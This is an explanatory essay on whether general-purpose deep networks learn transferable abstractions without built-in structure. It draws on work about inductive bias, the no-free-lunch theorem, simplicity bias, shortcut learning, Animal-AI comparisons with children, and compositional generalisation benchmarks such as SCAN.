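# Do deep networks trained on big data learn transferable abstractions without built-in constraints?

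## What does the question ask, and who disagrees about it?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses examples to train neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Chatbots, image recognisers and the strongest Go programs all use it. Researchers have long disagreed about what these networks learn from their examples. Some hold that a general-purpose network, given enough data and computing power, forms concepts that it can use in situations unlike any in its training. Others hold that it won't, or won't reliably, unless designers build in some structure, such as a division of scenes into objects or a procedure for looking several moves ahead. Philosophers had a version of this argument centuries earlier, when empiricists such as John Locke traced abstract ideas to experience and rationalists doubted that experience alone could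 produce them.

### Fitting a function to examples

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Layers of simple units connect the two lists. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. We can write the whole network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all the weights.

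Training starts from random weights. For each example with a known answer y, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as f(x; θ) gets further from y. It then works out how the average loss L would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η sets the step size. This method is called gradient descent, and using it to fit a flexible function to inputs and outputs is function approximation. A language model is trained the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the right answer. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for making this method work, found it "very surprising" that so simple a method works so well (*Deep Learning for AI*, 2021).

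Examples alone never settle which function is the right one. Suppose the training data pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. Both 2x and 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fit perfectly, but at x = 4 the first gives 8 and the second gives 14. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of them is its inductive bias. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) point to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learner generalises without such a bias. So "without built-in constraints" has to mean without a particular kind of bias, rather than without any.

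The question concerns explicit constraints, which are biases that designers build in on purpose. Convolution is the standard example. In an ordinary layer, each unit has a separate weight for every pixel, which means 10,000 weights per unit for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. A unit that detects vertical edges in the top left corner can't detect them anywhere else. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, slides over the whole image and applies the same nine weights at every position. If the picture shifts to the right, the output shifts with it. This design builds in the assumption that the same pattern is an edge wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn that from data.

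Object slots build in more structure. The designers divide the network's description of a scene into a fixed number of separate vectors (lists of numbers), each meant to hold one object, and apply the same operations to all of them. Training still determines what goes into each slot, but the designers chose to divide the scene into objects.

An implicit bias, by contrast, comes from a generic architecture and training method not designed for the task. Gradient descent, for example, may be more likely to find some of the functions that fit the data than others. The distinction is blurry. Goyal and Bengio count even a network's depth as an inductive bias, along with pretraining, the large first stage in which a network learns to predict raw data.

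### What counts as an abstraction

Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat abstraction as several related operations. An agent sees a similarity between different things, forms a concept that covers them all, and applies the concept to a new case to infer something about it. Their example is a five-year-old who goes to nursery by car and walks to the supermarket. From such trips she forms the concept of a journey, which includes a point of departure, a path, obstacles and a destination, but not details such as the colour of the car. When she later plays a computer game in which she has to fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she looks for a means of transport, perhaps a unicorn.

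On this account, the concept has to apply more widely than the experiences that gave rise to it. The greater the difference, the wider the "transfer gap" an agent can cross. Transfer means using in one setting what one learned in another. Ordinary machine learning tests don't measure it, because their test cases come from the same source as the training data. A network can do very well on these in-distribution cases and badly on out-of-distribution ones, which differ systematically from the training data.

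Shanahan and Mitchell thought the networks of 2022 fell far short of this standard. But the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018) had already concluded, in *Empiricism without Magic*, that convolutional networks form abstractions. He starts from a puzzle in Locke. Every triangle anyone has seen has a particular size, shape and position, so how does anyone arrive at an idea that covers them all? Buckner answers that brains and networks both learn to control for what engineers call nuisance variation, meaning differences in size, position or rotation that change the pixels a great deal but don't change the category.

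The mechanism is easiest to picture geometrically, with each image as a point in a space where similar-looking images lie close together. A cat seen from the front may lie nearer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Each stage of the network reshapes this space. Filters detect a feature, a threshold removes weak detections, and a pooling step merges detections from neighbouring positions so that small shifts no longer affect the result. After enough stages, the cats lie together, apart from the dogs.

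Convolution and pooling are built-in constraints. Buckner doesn't regard this as a defeat for empiricism, since no serious empiricist now claims that the mind starts with no structure. The current dispute is over whether our categories come mostly from machinery specific to one domain or from machinery that serves many.

The two accounts are compatible, because Buckner claims only that the networks model one component of intelligence. A network that correctly groups photographs of chairs taken from any angle has an abstraction in Buckner's sense. Shanahan and Mitchell want to know whether the network could do things like use that concept to work out that a chair will help someone reach a high shelf.

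### Food on a pillar

Their test case comes from Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena in which researchers recreate animal psychology experiments. A green sphere representing food sits on a pillar, too high for the player to reach. To get it, the player must push a tall box into the pillar and knock the sphere off. Of the children aged six to ten who tried this, 42% succeeded, and the rate among ten-year-olds was 60%. None of the programs from the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics succeeded.

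Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) made the comparison in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, testing 52 children and 30 of the programs entered in the competition on 40 tasks. The children did about as well as the programs at simple navigation and simple choices, and significantly better at everything else. But the average child also failed the pillar task, and the sample included only ten ten-year-olds. Some children can cross this gap, but these results are weak evidence that people in general cross it easily.

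The children and the programs also had very different experience before the test. The children watched a two-minute video and could replay some tutorial levels as often as they liked, though neither the video nor the tutorials showed anything on top of a pillar. But they had years of experience with wanting things out of reach and pushing one object with another. Many had also played video games, and their pattern of scores was correlated with practice at joystick games but not with age. The children had twice as long per task as the programs and could learn from one task to the next.

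Most of the programs used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding outcomes without showing it the correct steps. Their developers knew which objects the tests would contain but not the tests themselves. The winning entry, Trrrrr, trained for 70 million steps, according to *The Animal-AI Environment*, a later paper on the test bed. All of that training took place in an arena with a handful of object types. Trrrrr's developers also added a reward by hand for moving upwards, so that it would seek out ramps.

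So we can't tell from the pillar task whether the programs failed because they lacked built-in structure or because they lacked experience. A believer in general-purpose learning can fairly reply that 70 million steps in a nearly empty room are not big data in any interesting sense. There were signs of a deeper fault, because the programs' scores on an easy navigation task changed markedly when the experimenters changed the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling. Voudouris and colleagues suspected that the programs had learned shortcuts, which are patterns that predict success in training but fail when conditions change. But a more varied training arena might have fixed that too.

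Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested networks with much broader experience. They gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models that accept images. A model saw a still picture, wrote a short script of moves and turns, and received a new picture after the script ran. It could do this at most 30 times per task. The models passed some of the easiest levels but scored close to zero on most of the later ones, well behind the children. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference. Clumsy controls were part of the problem, since the models often lined up with the food but narrowly missed it.

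Later tests measure more directly whether models understand tools. *PhysToolBench* (2025) has models choose the best of several similar tools, find every tool a job needs, or judge whether a tool is in usable condition. The best model scored no higher than 63%, while people scored more than 90%. *Beyond APIs* (2026), which covers 13 models, identifies the weakness more precisely. Models that perceived a scene correctly still failed to match the tools in it to the task. They seem to have Buckner's kind of abstraction without enough of Shanahan and Mitchell's. Both tests came out before the strongest models of late 2026, so they show that the gap existed when the models were tested, but not that it will last.

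### Who holds what

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against built-in structure in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton found that in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had built their knowledge of the domain into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook those systems. He advised researchers to stop building in their ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build in only methods that can discover such things. He trusted two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with more computation.

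Sutton generalizes from a few histories, and his case against built-in constraints is less clear-cut than it sounds. In the vision example, he notes that modern networks kept convolution and certain invariances, which are symmetries that people built in.

In a widely cited 2017 paper, Brenden Lake and colleagues called for learners that start out with more built-in knowledge, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related criticism in a 2018 critique of deep learning. As early as 2001, he had doubted that ordinary networks learn rules with variables, such as "push something into a loose object and the object will move." The variables in such a rule are places that anything can fill.

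Goyal and Bengio also wanted more structure, though of a fairly general kind. They proposed that networks should store knowledge in small reusable pieces that apply to any suitable object, each depending on only a few variables. They thought larger datasets and more computation were important but not sufficient. They also made a concession that I think deserves more attention than it gets, as does much of the later evidence.

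They call built-in structure "training data in disguise". In their view, more data can make up for its absence, and its advantage may shrink on very large datasets. Any benefit should therefore be clearest when a network has to transfer to new tasks from few examples.

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton listed similar weaknesses in 2021. Networks needed far more examples than people do, performed poorly when conditions changed, and had made little progress on tasks that require a deliberate sequence of steps. But these three put more weight on learned representations. If a network represents Tuesday and Thursday by similar vectors, much of what it learns about one carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule about weekdays.

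Shanahan and Mitchell saw no barrier in principle to networks forming abstractions, but they found variable binding missing. This is the ability to fill a concept's open slots with whatever is present. In the pillar task, an agent might have a template in which it applies a tool to a target and the target moves. It would bind "tool" to the box and "target" to the sphere, then join this template to another about obtaining things. They called this account speculative, and allowed that a large enough language model, with enough text, might arrive at some general-purpose mechanism for completing patterns.

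Many people cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling up language models. When Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Sutton answered that language models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. On generalisation, he said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He argued that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm selects one that generalises well. Where networks do generalise well, he said, researchers have tinkered with them until they did.

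Patel objected that models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what such models have already seen, and that if only one solution gets all the problems right, finding it isn't generalisation. Patel's better example was programming, where many programs meet the same specification and models increasingly pick well-designed ones. Sutton mostly restated his view, which is an empirical claim about implicit bias. The example of 2x and its rival shows that this claim can be tested by training a network on data that leave several solutions open and seeing which one it finds.

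Sutton's view of what designers should build in has not changed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they scaled enormously and then reached the limits of human text. He also said that agents need abstractions and must find the right ones themselves, because these depend on the world the agent is in. He is therefore closer to Shanahan and Mitchell on what is missing than the usual picture of two camps suggests, though they disagree about how much designers should build in.

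### Three questions in one

This dispute involves several questions, and a person can answer them differently without contradiction. One is whether networks without explicit constraints apply their concepts to cases that differ systematically from the training data. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to be new to whoever attempts them, are a well-known attempt to measure this. Another is whether built-in structure still helps when data is plentiful. A network might transfer fairly well without object slots and better with them, so good transfer alone wouldn't show that structure is useless.

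The remaining part of the question is whether a network can learn to search and plan without a built-in planner. Search means examining several possible sequences of steps to find one that works. Planning means choosing an action by working out what later actions and states it leads to. People divide differently on this part than on the others, because Sutton counts search among the general methods that designers should build in, although a search procedure is as much a designed component as an object slot.

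AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows how hard it can be to tell which part of a system explains its success. It combined neural networks with a search procedure that simulated future moves. Lake and colleagues stressed the search, whereas Buckner stressed the networks and pointed out that with the search switched off, AlphaGo still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. This is good evidence that the networks had learned a lot about Go, but it doesn't show whether they looked ahead internally or simply recognised promising moves.

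In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that the field had no instance of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. He pointed out that in Go and mathematics, people already know the rules and can supply them. Taken literally, his claim is too strong. Shanahan and Mitchell had already cited several successful systems with learned predictive models, including MuZero, which plans its moves in board games and Atari games without being given the rules. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system discovered for itself, which makes it as much a claim about abstraction as about planning.

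## Can any learner generalise without a bias?

Taken literally, the answer is no, and a very small problem is enough to show why.

Imagine a lamp with three switches. Each switch is up (1) or down (0), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings. The wiring determines whether the lamp is on or off at each setting, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. A learner tries six of the eight settings. With the first switch down, the lamp is off at all four settings of the other two. With the first switch up and the second down, the lamp is on, whatever the third does. That leaves the two settings in which the first and second switches are both up. Four of the 256 wirings fit everything so far:

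| The lamp is on when... | Lamp at 1, 1, 0 | Lamp at 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the first switch is up | on | on |
| the first is up and the second is down | off | off |
| the first is up, unless the second and third are both up | on | off |
| the first is up, and either the second is down or the third is up | off | on |

At each untried setting, two of the four wirings turn the lamp on and two leave it off. If all 256 wirings were equally likely initially, these four are still equally likely, and any guess has an even chance of being right. Trying a seventh setting would leave two wirings, one that turns the lamp on at the eighth setting and one that leaves it off. The six observations fit all four wirings equally well, but most people would guess that the first switch works the lamp and the others do nothing. That's a good guess because people know something about how electricians wire lamps.

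David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for problems with two possible answers. Every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all such problems. This average gives equal weight to every possible target function, including the vast majority whose outputs look random. Under that assumption, a network with object slots has the same average accuracy as a network without them or random guessing.

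Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), picture each learner's performance as a curve over all possible problems. The area under every curve is the same, so a learner that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares the two theorems, noting that the one for learning counts only examples outside the training set, while the one for search concerns methods that look only at points they haven't yet sampled. Search and learning, the two general methods that Sutton trusts, therefore both depend on some fit between the method and its problems. However, these results don't favour explicit constraints over implicit biases.

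### What a flexible network can represent

Universal approximation theorems, in their usual form, show that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some network with enough units matches the function to within that margin over the whole range. George Cybenko proved a well-known one in 1989. These theorems can seem to imply that a network could generalise without a bias.

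This guarantees only that a good set of weights exists. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights, that a given number of examples will be enough, or that the network will behave sensibly outside the range. It also assumes that the network can be as large as necessary, but a network of fixed size is limited in what it can compute in one forward pass. And a network that can represent every function can represent all four wirings of the lamp, so its flexibility makes a bias more necessary.

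Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels given to n examples, each a list of d numbers. The first d weights place the examples at different points along a line. Each example then gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold that switches the unit on just before that example's position. Setting the output weights from left to right makes the total correct for each example in turn, because the units further along are still off. The n thresholds and n output weights make up the other 2n. For 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, about 103,000 weights are enough, even if the labels are shuffled.

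### Hidden factors that data can't identify

With enough observations, the learner would at least have worked out the lamp. For one kind of abstraction, unlimited data aren't enough.

Suppose a network is trained on unlabelled pictures of a single dot whose position and brightness vary independently. If it used one internal number for position and another for brightness, its representation would be called disentangled. Many researchers have seen such representations as a step towards reusable concepts. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can learn them from arbitrary unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

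Their proof constructs a rival account of the same pictures, in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by its rank, meaning the share of values that lie below it. Both factors are now spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each of these even spreads into a standard bell curve. Plotted against each other, the two factors form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud by, say, 30 degrees. It looks exactly as it did before, but each new coordinate is a mixture of position and brightness.
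4. Undo the second step and then the first, so that the new factors have the same distribution as the original ones.

The pictures could have come from the original factors or from the mixed ones. Each picture is equally likely under both accounts, so a method given only the pictures can't determine which account is right. If its representation separates the factors of one account, it mixes those of the other. The factors can be mixed at infinitely many angles, so there are infinitely many rival accounts. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, adds that the theorem ignores whatever structure real data may have, which could favour one solution in practice.

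They also looked for such help in practice by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Adding the strength of each method's penalty brought this to 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. Models that scored higher on separation didn't reliably need fewer examples for later tasks, but this is a weak test of whether separated factors are useful, because the methods rarely produced them.

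The theorem applies to a learner that passively receives separate pictures. Locatello and colleagues thought that pictures in time order, or a chance to interact with the scene, might provide the missing information. An agent that can dim the dot without moving it has evidence that no set of photographs contains. This partly supports Sutton's insistence on learning from experience, but it does not support doing without a bias.

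### Networks that can memorise noise

The networks people use generalise to new cases from the same source, so they must have a useful bias. Zhang and colleagues showed how hard it is to say where that bias comes from. They gave a random label to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and frogs. Then they trained standard networks on these pictures with the same settings they had used for the correct labels.

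| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer. They did the same when random pixels replaced the pictures. On ImageNet, which has a million pictures and 1,000 categories, a network still reproduced 95.2% of the random labels.

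Classical learning theory attributes good test results to limits on how flexible a learner's functions can be. If those functions can't fit arbitrary labels, then fitting the real ones is evidence that the learner has found a pattern. These networks can fit arbitrary labels, so that explanation fails for them. The usual techniques against memorising, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures, don't explain the results either. Zhang and colleagues switched them off for all the results in the table, and switching them on raised Inception's accuracy only to about 89%.

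The networks trained on true labels could therefore have memorised the training set without generalising, yet the functions they learned also worked on new pictures. Even the plain networks scored about 40 percentage points above chance. The convolutional networks scored much higher still, although they differ from the plain ones in more than convolution.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted all of them and their accuracy on new pictures fell gradually. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes an explanation that other theorists worked out for simpler models. In this explanation, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which makes the predictions, and narrow spikes that fit the mislabelled points with little effect on the area around them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*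 (2020), training first on random labels sometimes helped networks learn a later task on new pictures. At other times it hindered them because their later layers had become too specialised.

### A built-in lean towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias of plain networks on a problem equivalent to a lamp with seven switches. The switches have 128 possible settings, and a function assigns on or off to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained networks on 64 settings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and the networks, which had ten layers of 40 units, could represent all of them.

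To separate what the network contributes from what the data contribute, they used Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here f is a function and S is the training set. The prior, P(f), is the chance that an untrained network with random weights computes f. Mingard and colleagues estimated it by drawing 100 million sets of weights. The likelihood, P(S | f), is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the sum of the priors of all functions that fit S. So the data only eliminate functions, and the relative probabilities of those that remain are the same as before training.

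For the lamp, suppose that random weights gave the first wiring in the table 8% of the time, and the other three 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. After six observations these four share all the probability, and the first now has 8/10, or 80%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

For the seven-switch networks, the prior gave much higher probability to each simple function than to each complex one. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a compression program could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. But the chance of getting any particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so random weights were about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one.

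A slightly weaker preference for simple functions would upset this balance. If the chance fell as 2 to the power −0.9K instead, functions of complexity 100 would together turn up 32 times as often as functions of complexity 50. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by starting their networks with much larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex functions. The weakened networks still fitted their training data perfectly, but when the target was simple they did much worse on unseen settings than the original ones. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

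This is better evidence than earlier work on the same bias, because the experimenters varied the bias and saw performance change. Larger starting weights could also have affected training in other ways, but calculations from the prior and the likelihood closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. The evidence from images is less direct. Plain networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures also did worse with larger starting weights, but the likelihood was too hard to calculate at that size. Mingard and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, but they expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which training introduces.

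Simple functions take up so much of the space of possible weights that much of the selection for solutions that generalise well may happen before gradient descent starts. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained without gradients still generalised well. Sutton's objection that nothing in gradient descent selects such solutions therefore needs qualifying.

Gradient descent also favours some solutions over others. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and one training example that requires a + 2b = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. If the weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent moves them in the direction (1, 2), so they always end at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same is true of linear models in general when the weights start at zero. This doesn't show that the smallest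 solution is the right one, and on that question Sutton still has a point.

### Real data are far from random

A preference for simplicity helps only if the problems have simple answers. Goldblum and colleagues argue that most real problems do, and that the no-free-lunch theorem therefore matters little for them. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly none can produce the results of a million coin flips. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Treating every data set as equally likely therefore means assuming that data are nearly always noise.

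They tested whether this shared simplicity crosses domains by turning each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into a small image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks trained on these images predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated and the networks' built-in assumption about shifted patterns was useless.

They also gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and the largest version had the strongest bias towards simple sequences. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights were also far more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones, and this bias was stronger in trained versions.

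Goldblum and colleagues make a good case that the theorem's assumption doesn't hold in the real world, so the theorem can't show that every domain needs its own specially designed learner. But they go a little too far in concluding that the theorem should play no part in debates about how to design models, because it still explains why their own argument needs evidence about data as well as about networks.

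### Soft preferences and hard restrictions

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also worked on that paper, turned the argument into advice for designers in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson distinguishes restrictions, which rule functions out, from soft preferences, which favour some functions over others. Convolution, with its shared weights, is a restriction. Wilson recommends allowing every function and preferring the simple ones.

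Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power of x. Suppose the penalty is 2ʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ, and consider again the two functions that fit 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6. The line 2x has a penalty of 2 × 2² = 8. The other function, 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), multiplies out to x³ − 6x² + 13x − 6 and has a penalty of 8 + 144 + 338 + 36 = 526, so the learner picks the line. If a fourth example then pairs 4 with 14, the learner can switch to a curve, which a learner restricted to straight lines could not do. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind did as well as or better than both an unpenalised one and a simple quadratic, for every amount of data and every target he tried. Such models can also fit pure noise, so he does not consider the random-label results peculiar to neural networks.

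In an experiment that fits this advice, Mingard and colleagues put a hard limit on complexity, discarding every function above it. Raising the limit far beyond the target's complexity made little difference for networks with the normal preference for simplicity, because they rarely learned the more complex functions it allowed. For the learner that chose functions at random, errors rose steadily as the limit was raised.

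Wilson also cites work on symmetries, such as the fact that a molecule stays the same when it is rotated. Networks with only a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and they did much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately. But someone had to choose the symmetry and add the preference for it, so this is still an explicit constraint in the relevant sense, though a weaker one. Wilson's argument therefore counts more against rigid structure than against built-in structure in general.

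### Shortcuts are simple too

A preference for simple functions explains a good deal about accuracy on test cases like the training data. Whether it leads to abstractions is another matter. Wilson's guarantee has this form, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen beforehand, and n is the number of examples. If a network fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits, its error on new cases from the same source is at most about 26%, with 95% confidence. The formula gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution cases.

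Suppose that every chair in a collection of photographs stands on a wooden floor, and nothing else does. A network could learn to identify chairs by detecting wood grain in the lower half of the picture. In terms of pixels, that rule is probably much simpler than any rule based on seats and legs. It would therefore compress better and have a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee would no longer hold if the photographs included chairs on carpet. The seven-switch experiments give a hint of this problem, because networks with the normal preference for simplicity most often arrived at a function simpler than the true one.

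*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Object recognition took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution is unlikely to be right, even if it passes a test on held-out data. One proposal is to train a small network first. If that network succeeds at a supposedly difficult task, the data probably contain a shortcut.

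Sterkenburg and colleagues' more basic objection is that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation without some assumption about the problem. In their view, Wilson's formula doesn't provide that link, because it is only informative when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and a function's description can be short in one code but long in another. They also quote Damien Teney and colleagues (2025), who argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits images but not some other tasks, including those on tables of data. That is compatible with the airline-delay results, since a network can do well on tables without having the best bias for them.

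Whether an abstract rule is short depends on the code it is written in. "Push something into a loose object and the object will move" is a short rule for a learner that already represents objects, but it would be enormously long in terms of pixels. Building in object slots therefore changes which rules count as short. Pretraining might do the same without a designer, by giving a network features in which chairs are easy to describe. So a preference for simple rules doesn't settle the dispute between the two camps. Both need to explain how a learner comes to have a language in which the useful concepts are the simple ones.

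The choice of examples also matters. Ten million more chairs on wooden floors would not weaken the wood-grain rule. A chair on a carpet contradicts it, but a network might just memorise a handful of such exceptions, as networks did with random labels, and otherwise keep the rule. The exceptions have to be numerous and varied enough that the wood-grain rule plus a list of exceptions is more complicated than a rule about chairs.

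## Do networks recombine familiar concepts in new ways as data grows?

If every chair in the training photographs stands on a wooden floor, a network can learn to recognise the floor instead of the chair. To study this, researchers make data sets in which they control every combination. They might train a network on red circles, red squares and blue circles, then test it on blue squares. The ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training is called compositional generalisation. Networks get better at it as data grows, but mostly when the extra data include new combinations rather than more examples of old ones.

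### Commands and matrix puzzles

These experiments follow the model of SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command such as "jump twice and run" and must write out the actions JUMP JUMP RUN. If it has learned "jump" as a one-word command, and learned from other verbs what "after", "twice" and "around left" do, it should also produce the right actions for "jump around left after jump twice".

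Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time. The networks were almost perfect when commands were divided randomly between training and testing, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts. They did very badly when the test commands called for longer sequences of actions than any in training. In the hardest test, "jump" appeared in training only on its own, and the test commands all combined it with other words. The best network got 1.2% of these right, according to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019). Convolutional networks later did better in Dessì and Baroni's *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), but their errors weren't systematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned the rules either.

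SCAN is a narrow test. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to turn actions back into commands. They found that models that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other.

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, ran a similar experiment with pictures. They generated matrix puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver chooses the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight candidates. Each puzzle follows one to four rules. A rule combines a relation, an object and an attribute, as in "the colour of the shapes gets steadily darker". There are only 29 such rules, but the training set had 1.2 million puzzles.

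A standard convolutional network with 50 layers, ResNet-50, solved 42% of new puzzles of the familiar kinds. Random guessing gives 12.5%, and a network that received only the eight candidates, without the puzzle, reached 22.4%. The best network, at 62.6%, was one that Barrett and colleagues had designed to compare panels in pairs. They then tested it on puzzles that differed from the training set in specific ways:

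| What was new in the test puzzles | Familiar kinds of puzzle | Test puzzles | Test puzzles, after training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pictures | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Single rules made of familiar parts | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
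| Sizes or colours outside the training range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

The network could partly recombine whole rules it had already learned, but it was much worse at forming a new rule from a familiar relation and a familiar attribute. Barrett and colleagues would expect people to find this easy, since someone who understands a relation between the colours of lines can normally apply it to shapes too. The last column comes from networks also trained to identify the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle. This extra task helped a good deal with new pairs but hardly at all with the harder tests.

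So 1.2 million examples of a few rules weren't enough. Results on language data were more encouraging. *-CFQ* (2020) studied networks that translate questions into database queries. New combinations stayed difficult at every training size, but the networks kept improving as the training set grew.

### More pictures or more combinations

A dataset can grow by adding new combinations of concepts or more pictures of the same combinations, and Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the two in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They describe each picture by two concepts, such as colour and shape. Each concept has n possible values, so there are n² combinations. In training, each value appears in only k combinations. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and is tested on the other 8. Each combination has many pictures,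 which differ in things like position and rotation.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of images and had it name both values in every picture. For each result, they used the stage of training at which the network did best on the test itself, which gave it an advantage.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had trained on, but accuracy dropped by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations. For example, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits dropped by about 78% when the digits appeared in unseen colours. However, in each set of images, accuracy on at least one concept dropped by only 3 to 17%. Switching to a transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind most language models, did not improve accuracy.

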